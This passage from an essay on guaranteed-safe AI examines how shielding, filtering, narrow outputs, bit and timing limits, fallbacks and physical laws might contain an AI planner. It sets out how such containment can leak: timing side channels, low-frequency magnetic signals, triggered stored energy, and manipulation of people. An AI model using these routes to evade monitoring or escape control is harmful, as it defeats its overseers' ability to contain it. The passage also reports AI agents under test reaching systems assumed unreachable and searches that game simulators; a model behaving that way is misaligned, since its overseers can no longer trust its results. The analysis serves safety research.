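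For example, the digital model leaves out the moments when a gate is switching, and a clock makes them harmless. Suppose signals take 3 to 8 nanoseconds to pass through one part of a circuit, and the clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds. Storage elements pass values on only at a tick, and by then every gate has settled. The designer does not need to know which signal arrived first, and it does not matter if a gate slows by a nanosecond as it warms up.

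The clock also makes feedback manageable. If designers put a clocked storage element between an inverter's output and its input, the impossible equation x = NOT x becomes

next x = NOT (current x)

and the value simply alternates between 0 and 1, changing once per tick. Designers therefore ban loops that lack such an element.

A clock helps a verifier too. Thompson points out in *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* that a clocked digital circuit is a finite-state machine, so a finite list of 0s and 1s describes its state completely. Without a clock, the description must also include the relative timing of the signals, which can vary continuously.

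A properly clocked circuit on the tone discriminator's chip would have behaved as its logic diagram predicted. So the logic model's accuracy depends on both the chip and how people use it. Omohundro makes a similar comparison when he defends guaranteed-safe AI, citing the design rules that semiconductor engineers follow so that their chips behave as intended.

### Applying the method to a planner

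In the earlier notation, engineers can make the model f correct by limiting the actions a, holding the hidden state h steady, or weakening h's influence on the tracked variables m. They also have to stop the planner from causing harm in h itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have written adequate world models by hand for some aircraft and self-driving cars, where the operating environment is known or controllable. For models based on physics, they suggest adding to the specification a requirement that the system stay within the conditions where the physical theories are accurate. The verifier then has to check both that a plan stays within the model's limits and that it is safe within them.

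### Shielding and filtered power

A closed metal room weakens radio waves entering or leaving it. It could have kept computer signals away from Layzell's circuits, and it could stop a planner's hardware from transmitting to equipment outside.

Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB cuts the power by a factor of ten. A shield of 100 dB therefore cuts it by a factor of 10¹⁰. If a device inside transmits 1 milliwatt, the power that gets out is

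10⁻³ W ÷ 10¹⁰ = 10⁻¹³ W, or 0.1 picowatts

Builders can shield a room against radio signals. The US National Security Agency's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), also known as NSA 94-106, sets requirements for such rooms. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, these include 100 dB of shielding at 10 GHz. To meet them, a room needs shielding on all six sides, a shielded door, electrical filters, and treatment of every point where a pipe or cable passes through.

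A leak of 0.1 picowatts can still carry a usable signal. At room temperature, thermal noise in a radio channel 1 kHz wide has a power of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts. A receiver just outside the room that caught a thousandth of the escaping power would get a signal about 25 times stronger than this noise, enough for slow communication. The shield limits the leak to a known size, but someone still has to decide whether a leak of that size matters.

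Shielding also depends on frequency. ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026) describes a commercial room that provides 100 dB between 10 and 40 GHz and 110 dB at many lower radio frequencies. Against magnetic fields at 1 kHz, one of the two tones in Thompson's experiment, the room provides only 20 dB, which weakens the field by a factor of ten. A planner's designers could therefore truthfully quote "100 dB" for a room that still lets through low-frequency magnetic signals.

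Engineers test a shield by placing a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, then comparing the reading with one taken without the shield. They need to repeat this at several frequencies and around the doors and seams. A US government guide, NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), provides for extra test points and a final test in service. Canada's *Criteria for the Design, Fabrication, Supply, Installation and Acceptance Testing* (1999) also covers periodic inspection, maintenance and record-keeping, so checks need to continue after the room opens.

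Power cables need filters because the cables carry signals through the wall. A filter would weaken incoming disturbances like the one from the soldering iron that stopped some of Layzell's oscillators. It would also hide changes in the current that the planner's computer draws, which someone outside the room could otherwise monitor, as Thompson and Layzell monitored the tone discriminator's current. Engineers can test a filter by putting a known disturbance on one side and measuring how much reaches the other.

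### Narrowing the outputs

A planner has to send something out to be useful, but engineers can at least make each link one-way. For example, an optical fibre with a light source at the sensor end and only a detector at the planner's end can bring in sensor readings but cannot carry a reply. An inspector can confirm this by looking at the hardware. A separate link takes the planner's proposals to the verifier.

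Engineers can also limit how much information that second link carries. Choosing one of 2ᵏ permitted plans conveys at most k bits, so a planner limited to 1,024 plans sends at most 10 bits. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have suggested a stricter version for problems with a single correct answer. The planner must prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer would be. It can then only give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of what it sends and has almost no room for a hidden message.

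An engineer measures compliance by counting bits, and the count must include the information carried by timing. If the planner can choose among 1,024 distinguishable moments to reply, it can send another 10 bits without changing a word. Releasing every reply at a fixed time removes this side channel, much as a clock stops small differences in delay from affecting a digital circuit. A single bit may be enough to open a valve, however, so the bit count doesn't measure how much damage a message can do.

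Fixed actuators limit the damage more directly. The planner that filled a flat with carbon monoxide could do so because it controlled the air vents as well as the gas heater. If the vents have no motor and nobody carries out the planner's suggestions about draughts, it can only adjust the burner. An inspector can check this by listing the motors and valves connected to the planner and measuring the range of each one. The restriction helps even if nobody has thought of carbon monoxide, since the air keeps flowing as it did when people used the heater safely. It does not help if the planner runs the burner in a new way that produces much more carbon monoxide.

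Thompson relied on a restriction of this kind himself, since the one-way connections inside his chip made every string safe to try.

Omohundro's proposed DNA-synthesis machine makes only sequences on an approved list, a restriction that is easy to check. An engineer can test the machine by requesting sequences that differ from an approved one by a single letter, and could also prove that the program comparing requests with the list is correct.

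Dalrymple and colleagues mention a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This offers weaker protection than a machine that makes only approved sequences, because a list of forbidden sequences permits every danger that nobody has discovered. An approved list still has a gap, since a customer might order two harmless pieces and join them later. The board that draws up the list would have to consider combinations, and the machine's makers would have to keep people from bypassing the check. For hardware of this kind, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's secret keys.

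### Short horizons and a trusted fallback

Some hidden effects, such as soot collecting in a burner, take time to matter. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a planner's actions for a limited period, after which the system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A timer that the planner can't alter is enough to enforce this.

A short period also gives the verifier less to prove. At the error rate used earlier, one in 10,000 per step, shortening a plan from 1,000 steps to 100 raises the guaranteed probability of safety from about 90 per cent to 99 per cent. But running ten 100-step plans in a row brings it back to about 90 per cent, unless someone detects or clears the errors that carry over from one plan to the next, such as soot left in the burner when the timer runs out.

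A runtime monitor can catch some of these errors and hand control to a trusted fallback when observations contradict the model. The fallback has to suit the task. Dalrymple and colleagues note, for example, that switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be unsafe.

The heated flat from the discussion of disturbance bounds can show how this works. The flat is x degrees warmer than the air outside, and an hour later the difference is 0.9x + u, plus up to 0.5 from everything except the planner, which sets u between −1 and 1. Suppose the specification forbids x from exceeding 12, and the fallback is a plain controller that removes 1 degree every hour. The monitor lets the planner act only if the worst case for the next hour is acceptable:

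0.9x + u + 0.5 ≤ 12

When x is 11.6, the monitor allows full heating because, under the model, x would rise to at most 11.94. But the engineers have overlooked machinery in the flat below, and heat from outside the planner's control actually adds 0.9 degrees an hour. As a result, x reaches 12.34 and exceeds the limit. The monitor detects 0.9 degrees of warming that the planner did not cause, which is more than the model's maximum of 0.5, and switches to the fallback. An hour later, x is down to about 11.

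The fallback is more robust than the planner because it always cools. Starting from any x up to 12, it can keep the flat within the limit even if outside heat adds 2.2 degrees an hour, over four times the model's allowance. This fits what Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, which is that the backup system's world model should make weaker assumptions than the main one. The fallback also makes the proof easier, because the verifier only has to check the next hour or two and show that the fallback could still take over.

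The monitor detected the machinery only after the flat had exceeded the limit. This delay is acceptable for an extra third of a degree, but not for irreversible harm. A monitor that measured only temperature would also never detect carbon monoxide.

### Restrictions are physical claims too

In a reply to Omohundro (2024) in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, the mathematician Jobst Heitzig wrote that since every model is wrong to some extent, it is unclear what a guarantee about a model guarantees. Restricting the environment does not avoid this problem, because "the shield provides 100 dB" and "the filter blocks disturbances" are claims about physical objects, and either may be false.

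The filtering in Layzell's laboratory did not protect his oscillators from the soldering iron. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had reached external systems that the test designs treated as unreachable. Builders can also follow the wrong standard. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, published by In Compliance Magazine, warns that a foil named in one US government specification for secure rooms cannot provide 100 dB of attenuation above 1.5 GHz, so it is unsuitable for a room that must meet NSA 94-106.

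The engineer's best reply is that claims about the environment are much easier to test than the claim that a world model includes every relevant channel, which no instrument can verify. For example, two people with a transmitter and a receiver can measure whether a wall provides 100 dB of attenuation at 10 GHz. This ease of testing is the main reason to prefer restricting the environment to extending the model wherever both are possible.

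But the advantage applies to each restriction separately, and someone still has to decide which restrictions a planner needs. A radio shield does little against vibration through the floor, and neither a shield nor a filter affects what people do after reading the planner's output. A general limit on energy or information might cover routes nobody has listed, but most of the restrictions above address routes somebody had already thought of.

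The comparison with digital logic is also weaker than it looks, because a gate restores its signal as well as restricting it. If a disturbance raises a 0-volt input to half a volt, the gate still reads it as 0 and outputs a clean value, so the error doesn't reach the next gate. A shield or filter only reduces a disturbance, and an amplifier further along can make it large again, as the evolved radios did. The exact-match check in Omohundro's machine is closer to a logic gate, because a sequence that differs from every approved one by a single letter produces no DNA. Restrictions that reject everything outside a fixed set seem safer than ones that only weaken it.

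### What restriction costs

Thompson's experiments were partly a protest against design rules. Thompson and colleagues argue that rules introduced to keep a model valid also limit which circuits people can build, so designers never find the ones the rules exclude. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the tone discriminator used significantly less silicon than a human designer would need with the same resources, though he admitted a genius might prove him wrong.

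Thompson says it may often be sensible to clock a circuit, even though this leaves some of the hardware's ability unused. One of his examples is a robot controller evolved in a simulation that runs faster than real time, which makes the search quicker. Before engineers put the controller in a real robot, they have to slow it down to match the world. They can do this by slowing its clock, but they cannot slow all the physics of an unclocked circuit by the same amount.

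How much this approach limits a planner depends on the task. A DNA machine limited to approved sequences cannot make a new medicine until the board approves it. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more useful system that would accept new sequences likely to benefit people and reject harmful ones. Its world model would have to cover how molecular structure relates to disease, so the problem Hatfield-Dodds raised about human biology would apply again.

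Developers may drop a restriction that they find too burdensome. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that expensive safety measures create this temptation, but expect some of their methods to become cheaper with reuse, since developers could check many AI systems against the same specifications. Similarly, the cost of a shielded room is spread over every planner that uses it. But reuse doesn't reduce the usefulness lost each time a restriction rules out a good plan.

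Making the environment fit the model has the fewest drawbacks when the planner can do its whole job through a narrow output. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that works only with a theorem prover (a program that checks formal proofs) and can do nothing except add proven statements to a library. It loses little by having no other way to act, although the prover still runs on a physical computer, whose memory and timing can fail in ways the prover's logic does not include. A planner that runs a power grid is at the other extreme, because its job is to change surroundings that contain millions of people and devices its designers cannot restrict.

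## The view that physical laws can bound effects without a list of channels

An engineer who shields a room or filters a power cable has to think of each route by which a planner could affect the outside world. Physical laws apply to every route, including those nobody has thought of. For example, radio waves, vibration and heat all carry energy, so a limit on the energy leaving a box limits all of them. Some supporters of guaranteed-safe AI hope to base their proofs on such laws.

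### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. In a comment on the LessWrong post *provably safe ai*, Omohundro calls mathematical proof and the laws of physics the only absolute guarantees we have. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) similarly wants harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics", however clever the adversary is.

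They propose to control dangerous equipment with provably compliant hardware, which checks that each action obeys formal rules before taking it. A graphics processor might run only programs that have a proof of safety, and a plane might block any attempt to fly it into a building. For the software running on such hardware, they write, these guarantees would be like immutable laws of physics, making it as impossible to run forbidden code as to build a perpetual motion machine.

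This comparison claims too much, because no arrangement of matter can create energy, but a processor follows its rules only if its makers built it correctly and nobody has altered it since. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a way past the chip's security. This charging breaks no physical law, and it resembles the drifting charge that Thompson and Layzell guessed was timing the pulses in the tone discriminator. Tegmark and Omohundro list detecting such flaws as an unsolved problem.

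They also argue that proof is the only safe foundation. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they infer that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI system may well find out how. But the theorem applies only to the axioms as written. If these describe digital logic, a missing proof means that digital logic permits a violation, though the physical chip may not. A proof rules out violations only in digital logic, so the chip may still allow one.

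The proposal therefore needs axioms that are true of the physical world, and Omohundro thinks that physics already provides them.

### A short list of carriers

Omohundro relies on the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that we have good reason to think the laws underlying everyday life are completely known. These laws make up the "Core Theory", which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity. It describes all ordinary matter with a short list of particles and forces.

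The Core Theory is an effective field theory, meaning that it is accurate only below a certain energy. Carroll's main point is that such a theory includes a statement of where it applies. Once physicists have tested the theory within some range of energies and interaction strengths, they can expect it to stay accurate throughout that range. Omohundro summarizes the Core Theory as covering everything in ordinary human experience at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts (eV). For comparison, a chemical bond involves less than 10 eV, and reactions in the sun about 10⁸ eV.

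In quantum field theory, if an undiscovered particle can affect ordinary matter, then collisions between ordinary particles can also produce it. Physicists have run enormous numbers of such collisions, so any particle they have missed must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to matter in a kitchen or a computer. Precise measurements of how objects attract each other would also have revealed a new long-range force, unless it were extremely weak.

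*Physics in 100 Years* (2015) similarly claims that the Core Theory completes the analysis of matter "for practical purposes", including those of chemists and engineers. Neither paper offers a way to predict what a brain or an economy will do.

If Carroll is right, only matter, electromagnetic fields and gravity can carry an influence through a closed surface at everyday energies. Matter includes stray particles such as neutrons, and electromagnetic fields include light and radio waves. The two nuclear forces reach no further than about the width of an atomic nucleus. Sound and conducted heat are already covered, because both are atoms pushing on their neighbours through electromagnetic forces.

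In the notation used earlier, if m contained the full state of all these fields, h would contain nothing that could affect everyday life. So a sufficiently basic ontology may be complete even though no engineering model is. The electronics experiments fit this claim well. The designers' models left out the current through the oscilloscope, the charge on a visitor's hand, the signals from the laboratory's computers and the disturbance from the soldering iron, but all of these were electromagnetic, so the Core Theory covers them.

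A short list of carriers also makes it more realistic to watch for every physical effect. Tegmark and Omohundro would like security devices to detect every physically possible attack, and suggest sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure. But each carrier can take endlessly many forms. A radio sensor, for example, may respond at one frequency and miss a signal at another.

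### Could the list be wrong?

*On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof of safety based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the broader point that we might be wrong about how the world works.

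New physics usually leaves old predictions intact where people had already tested them. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but engineers can still use Newton's to design bridges. *Physics in 100 Years* predicts that later theories will add to the Core Theory while its core persists. Goertzel's worry therefore seems small for an energy limit with some margin, and larger for a proof that depends on fine detail.

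*Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019) objects that the laws of physics are not exact. Newton's mechanics, for example, becomes exact only in the limit where speeds are tiny compared with that of light. A safety bound can tolerate this, because an error of one part in a million hardly matters if the bound allows for twice the expected energy. But the paper also doubts that microscopic laws could govern everything in large systems. If they don't, a complete list of particles would leave out some causes.

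The remaining doubt is whether the Core Theory fully describes the physics of conscious beings. According to *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020), we have virtually no direct evidence on this. That is a fair point about direct tests, but brains are made of the same atoms that physicists have tested elsewhere. Only a surprising discovery would make this doubt a practical problem for a proof about a machine.

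### Energy and the speed of light

Imagine a closed surface around a box. Conservation of energy gives

net energy out ≤ energy supplied + releasable energy stored at the start

If the box receives 1 kilowatt of electricity for a day, the first term is 1,000 watts × 86,400 seconds, or 86.4 megajoules (MJ). The box can therefore release at most 86.4 MJ beyond what it already stores, about the energy in two and a half litres of petrol. This limit holds whatever is inside the box and however the energy leaves it.

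The bound applies only to the net flow through the surface as a whole, because a heat pump that draws 1 kilowatt of electricity can deliver 3 kilowatts of heat on one side by cooling the other. It also doesn't limit how fast the energy comes out. If the box stored its 1-kilowatt supply for a day and released it in a thousandth of a second, the average power during the release would be 86.4 gigawatts.

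The stored energy is harder to bound. By Einstein's formula E = mc², each kilogram in the box contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, about a billion times the day's supply. Ordinary materials can release only a minute fraction of this, but an inspector has to know which materials are present to say how much. The energy limit thus replaces a list of channels with a list of batteries, fuels and radioactive materials, which is usually much easier to check.

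The speed of light, c, sets another limit. An action cannot affect anything at distance d until a time d/c has passed. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and could cross the Earth's diameter in about 43 milliseconds if nothing were in the way. After a twentieth of a second, this limit therefore no longer rules out any effect on Earth.

The speed-of-light limit is more useful for checking where a machine is. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest AI hardware that uses satellite positioning to find its location and operates only in permitted places. An inspector could check the location independently by sending the hardware an unpredictable question that can be answered only with a secret key stored inside it. If the correct reply arrives within a millisecond, the key is no more than 150 kilometres away, because a signal can travel at most 300 kilometres there and back in that time. No unknown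 channel could help a more distant machine answer in time. The inspector must also be sure that nobody has copied the key.

### How much information energy can carry

Claude Shannon's formula gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information reliably:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the width of the frequency range the channel uses) in hertz, and S and N are the powers of the signal and the noise. For example, the faint leak from the shielded room in the previous section had a bandwidth of 1 kHz and a signal 25 times as strong as the noise. Its capacity is 1,000 × log₂(26), or about 4,700 bits per second, enough for a page of text every few seconds.

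To use the formula, someone has to know the bandwidth and noise of a particular channel, so it cannot directly cover channels nobody has found. But it does imply a more general limit. Thermal noise has a power of kTB, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. If the signal power stays fixed while the bandwidth grows, the capacity approaches

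C = S / (kT ln 2)

Each bit therefore takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. According to Landauer's principle, kT ln 2 is also the least heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit.

This minimum is so small that it hardly restricts anything. Suppose a 10-millivolt signal reaches an input with a resistance of 100 MΩ, a value like that of the open switch in the evolved radio. Its power is

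(0.01 V)² ÷ 10⁸ Ω = 10⁻¹² W

or one picowatt. Dividing by the minimum energy per bit gives a limit of about 3.5 × 10⁸ bits a second, enough for dozens of high-definition films at once. If the box with the 1-kilowatt supply spent its whole day's energy on messages, the limit would be 3 × 10²⁸ bits. A receiver with less noise than a room-temperature one could do better still.

Real channels carry far less than the energy limit. If the circuit behind the input responds only within a 10 kHz band, thermal noise is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts, and Shannon's formula gives a capacity of about 146,000 bits a second, less than a thousandth of that limit. The energy limit holds without knowledge of the circuit, but it is too loose to use. The lower figure depends on the circuit's bandwidth, which an engineer can get wrong by overlooking a parasitic effect.

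### What a controller can do without information

Another approach is to limit what a planner knows. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a bound on how precisely any controller can steer a system. They measure uncertainty about the system's state X by its entropy, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A coin that is equally likely to show heads or tails has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is certain to show heads has an entropy of 0. A controller has to reduce a system's entropy to bring it reliably to a chosen state.

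An open-loop controller acts without observing the system, while a closed-loop controller uses feedback. The theorem relates the two:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

The left side is the entropy reduction that feedback achieves. On the right, ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without observation, and I(X;C) is the information the controller has gathered about the system. Each bit of this information can therefore increase the entropy reduction by at most one bit.

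Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a controller that can either leave a bit alone or flip it. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, it stays that way whichever action the controller chooses without measuring it, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that measures the bit first can flip it if it is 1 and leave it alone if it is 0. The bit then always ends up as 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy.

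They also consider a chaotic system, in which small uncertainties grow. If the uncertainty doubles at each step, a controller has to gather at least one bit per step to keep it from growing. To hold the state within an interval, the controller must measure the state to within half the interval's width at each step.

The proof treats the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed whole whose total entropy stays constant. It has the kind of generality that a proof about omitted channels needs, because it doesn't refer to any specific device and its probabilities may stand for an unknown environment or unmodelled dynamics.

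Later work has extended the result. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that over many control steps only new information reduces entropy, so measuring the same thing twice does not double the reduction. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) mentions an extension by Delvenne and Sandberg from entropy to more general measures of cost. But Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves open whether the result covers controllers with memory, learning and adaptation, and a capable planner would have all three.

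The theorem suggests that a planner with few observations can steer the world only crudely, but relying on this for AI safety has three problems. First, a planner trained on a large part of the internet already has a great deal of information about the world, and I(X;C) includes it. Second, some control needs no information. In the earlier model of a heated flat, the temperature difference from outdoors shrinks by a tenth every hour, so uncertainty about the starting temperature fades by about 0.15 bits an hour even if nobody reads a thermometer. Third, much harm needs no precision. Burning down a house, for example, increases entropy, and the theorem does not limit increases.

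### Triggering stored energy

The most serious weakness of the energy limit is that a small signal can release energy stored elsewhere. A spark of about 0.3 millijoules can ignite a mixture of methane and air, and burning each kilogram of methane releases about 50 MJ, more than 10¹¹ times the energy of the spark. Energy is conserved, but nearly all of it comes from the gas. The small-gain condition described earlier fails badly in such surroundings, because limiting the planner's output does little to bound its effects when something outside amplifies that output a hundred billion times.

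To bound the total effect, the earlier inequality needs another term:

energy released outside ≤ energy leaving the box + energy outside that it can trigger

The new term depends on what is near the box and what could set those things off. Calculating it therefore requires an inventory of the surroundings, which is a form of the channel list that the method was supposed to avoid. This inventory is short for a box in an empty concrete cellar, but it includes most of the world's machinery if the box is connected to the internet.

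People are also part of the surroundings, and they can act on very little information. Tegmark and Omohundro report that for 15 years the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000". An eight-digit code contains less than 27 bits, which take at least 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules to transmit at room temperature. The energy limit would not prevent such a message, or one that persuades somebody to order a chemical or reveal a password. *proveably safe self driving cars*, a LessWrong discussion, makes the related point that software remains open to attackers who trick its users even if it has no known technical flaw.

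Tegmark and Omohundro expect powerful AI systems to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. This is one reason they want secure hardware, rather than a small group of officials, to enforce the rules for the most dangerous actions. This makes sense for a missile silo, where engineers can list the actions and lock each one, but hardware locks cannot cover everything a person might do after reading a message.

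Living things make the problem worse because they multiply. A coronavirus genome has about 30,000 letters of at most 2 bits each, so a message of about 60,000 bits could describe it. Someone would need equipment and skill to turn that message into a virus, but each new copy would then draw its energy and materials from an infected person. A limit on what left the planner's box would not limit how far the virus then spread.

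### From particles to harm

A limit in joules or bits also does not determine which effects are harmful. The planner that sealed a flat to save fuel released less energy than an ordinary heater would have, so it would comply with any energy limit that permitted normal heating. The Core Theory can represent the carbon monoxide in the flat as an arrangement of particles, but someone still has to specify that the gas is dangerous to breathe.

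Omohundro accepts that working out which actions to guard against, and what the rules should be, is essential and "not at all trivial". He thinks coarse rules would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that the first ones could be digital versions of existing rules, such as those for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Such rules are a reasonable place to start, but they refer to organisms, equipment and people, so a proof has to connect them to the particles and fields of the Core Theory.

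In principle, one could make this connection by solving the basic equations, but that is impossible for a real device. Thompson's point about coupled equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon already applied to ordinary circuit physics, which is far simpler than quantum field theory. Describing the general quantum state of 300 two-state particles takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the visible universe. *Future Summary* expresses as much confidence in the known laws as Carroll does, but says that physicists can deduce quantitative results directly from them only in special, simple cases.

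Physicists work through a series of approximations, from quantum theory to the behaviour of materials and then to circuits. At each level they leave out what they judge negligible, and they often use measurements for what they cannot calculate. They can therefore omit a channel at any of these steps, even though the underlying theory is complete.

Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this problem. One challenge they set for other researchers is to bound the error in treating a physical device as a computation and translate it into limits on the device's behaviour. If someone managed this at every level, a proof about the simple model would also apply to the physical device. Without such bounds, the completeness of the Core Theory shows only that a suitable model exists.

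### Where the limits give a useful guarantee

Conservation laws are an exception, because they hold for every solution of the equations, including those nobody can compute. They give useful guarantees when the harm requires a known minimum of energy, time or information.

Engineers make some equipment for mines and refineries "intrinsically safe" by limiting the electrical energy and heat it can release, even under specified faults, to less than would ignite the surrounding gas. They don't have to predict every path a spark might take. For example, a one-microfarad capacitor charged to 5 volts stores 12.5 microjoules, less than a twentieth of what it takes to ignite methane. The guarantee depends on both a physical limit on the device and a measured fact about its surroundings. If the gas were hydrogen, which ignites at less than a tenth of the energy methane needs, that margin would almost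 disappear.

Secret keys allow a similar guarantee about information. Suppose a lock opens only with a random 128-bit key, and at most 10 bits of information about the key can have reached the planner by any route. The planner's chance of guessing the key on the first attempt is then at most 2¹⁰ ÷ 2¹²⁸, or 2⁻¹¹⁸, however intelligent it is. Prior knowledge of the world doesn't help, because the key was chosen at random. The weak point is the 10-bit figure, because energy limits are far too loose to establish it. Engineers would have to derive it from the design of the key store and its surroundings, which means relying on claims about particular channels.

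The limits are much less useful for a planner with broad powers over its surroundings. A planner that runs a power grid controls gigawatts, so an energy limit high enough for the grid to work would also allow enormous damage. The limit could not prevent a blackout, because the grid delivers less energy during a blackout than in normal operation.

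## Does the search get feedback from the real physics?

Thompson and Layzell scored the evolved circuits on real hardware. Without that, a circuit could not have scored higher by using an effect missing from the design model. A planner that compares plans only inside a model can't score a plan higher for using an effect the model lacks. How relevant the circuits are to a planner therefore depends on where the planner's feedback comes from.

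A planner might search using only a model and try just its final plan in the real world. It might instead try many plans in the real world and keep the ones that work. Or it might learn from real-world data and then submit its plans to a verifier whose world model covers less than the data did. In practice, Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal would probably be closest to the third arrangement, since its planner can be any powerful AI system.

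### What selection adds

Suppose a random design has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using some hidden effect in a way that improves its real performance. An engineer who builds one design without comparing it with others has that chance of building such a design. A search that scores 250,000 random designs on hardware, about as many as Thompson's did, should come across

250,000 × 1/10,000 = 25

of them. The chance of missing them all is (1 − 1/10,000)^250,000, or about 1 in 70 billion.

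A search of the same size inside a model also tries about 25 such designs. But using the effect doesn't change a design's score there, so the design the search picks still has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it.

This calculation assumes that trials are independent, that the rate stays constant, and that a design's score in the model is unrelated to the hidden effect, but none of these assumptions holds in real searches.

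Trials are not independent, because offspring resemble their parents. If all 50 circuits in each of Thompson's generations had been identical, the search would have made only 5,000 independent draws. Successes would arrive 50 at a time, so the expected number would still be 25, but the chance of any success would fall to about 39 per cent. Trials on hardware can also affect one another physically. Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000) point out in *Mixtrinsic Evolution* that charge left on a chip by one candidate can change how the next one behaves.

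The rate also varies. Suppose a useful effect needs two separate changes to a design, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000. Only one random design in 100 million has both, so 250,000 random trials would almost certainly miss it. If the score rewards the first change by itself, the search should find that change in about 10,000 trials and the second in roughly another 10,000. Bird and Layzell's search for oscillators had a first step of this kind because it rewarded amplitude by itself.

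The figure of 25 illustrates how selection works but is not an estimate. Nobody has measured the rate for circuits, let alone for an AI system's plans.

### Search in a model alone

A search that gets no feedback from the real world has a different weakness, because its score rewards designs that exploit errors in the model. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of this. Karl Sims, for example, evolved virtual creatures to swim in a simulator that calculated movement in small time steps. The errors in each step grew when a creature moved fast, and the search found creatures that gained free energy from these errors by rapidly twitching small body parts.

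A later simulator for soft robots used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, to save computation. The search reduced the creatures' bodies to a few cells, which sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them out, and the resulting vibration moved them along.

William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why the program had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" The physicists corrected the model, but the next results broke another physical law, and the collaboration ended.

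The most worrying example for safety is a controller that Robert Feldt evolved in 1997 to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The search arrived at a braking force too large for the computer to store, which the program recorded as zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, so the controller got a perfect score. A verifier using the same simulator would have approved it, since a force of zero satisfies any upper limit.

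These designs existed only in simulation, but Stoica's group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA research centre, tested simulated designs on a real chip with 8 transistors and 24 programmable switches. In *Evolutionary experiments with a fine-grained reconfigurable architecture* (1999), Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues evolved circuits with a bell-shaped response in a simulation of the chip. Several met their requirements, but only a fraction of these worked on the chip itself.

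In the later mixtrinsic experiments, the group evolved an AND gate in simulation. The circuit with the highest score failed on the chip, while another good one worked. Stoica and colleagues list many possible reasons for such failures, including simplified models, unknown starting charges and the limits of the test equipment. The failure therefore doesn't prove that the best circuit had exploited an error in the simulator, though one would expect such a circuit to fail on the chip.

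Žaloudek and Sekanina (2008), in *Transistor-Level Evolution of Digital Circuits Using a Special Circuit Simulator*, give better numbers, although they compared two simulators and built no circuits. Their search used a simplified simulator about 200 times faster than Spice, the standard circuit simulator, and they then checked the successful circuits in Spice. One task was to design a multiplexer, a circuit that passes on one of two inputs. When the search could use up to 15 transistors, all 100 runs produced a circuit that worked in the fast simulator, and 49 of these also worked in Spice. With a limit of 8 transistors, 95 runs succeeded in the fast simulator but only 19 in Spice. Perhaps stricter demands lead a search to designs that depend on the model's errors, or perhaps small circuits are harder to get right.

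Search in simulation can also produce designs that work when built. *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation* (Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, 2004) describes a gate, evolved in simulation, that switches between two logical functions when its supply voltage changes. The team used a wider set of simulated tests than usual and then had the gate manufactured. It behaved much as it had in simulation.

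A circuit that exploits a simulator error usually doesn't work, which is annoying but harmless. The planner that sealed a flat to save fuel also searched only in its model, but its result was worse. The calculation above assumed that the model's score is unrelated to the hidden effect, but sealing the flat both saves fuel and traps carbon monoxide. The chance that such a planner picks a dangerous plan could therefore be far higher than 1 in 10,000, and it rises as the planner gets better at saving fuel.

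Keeping the search inside a model protects against hidden effects that are unrelated to the score, but not against side effects of the actions that score well.

### Search scored in the world

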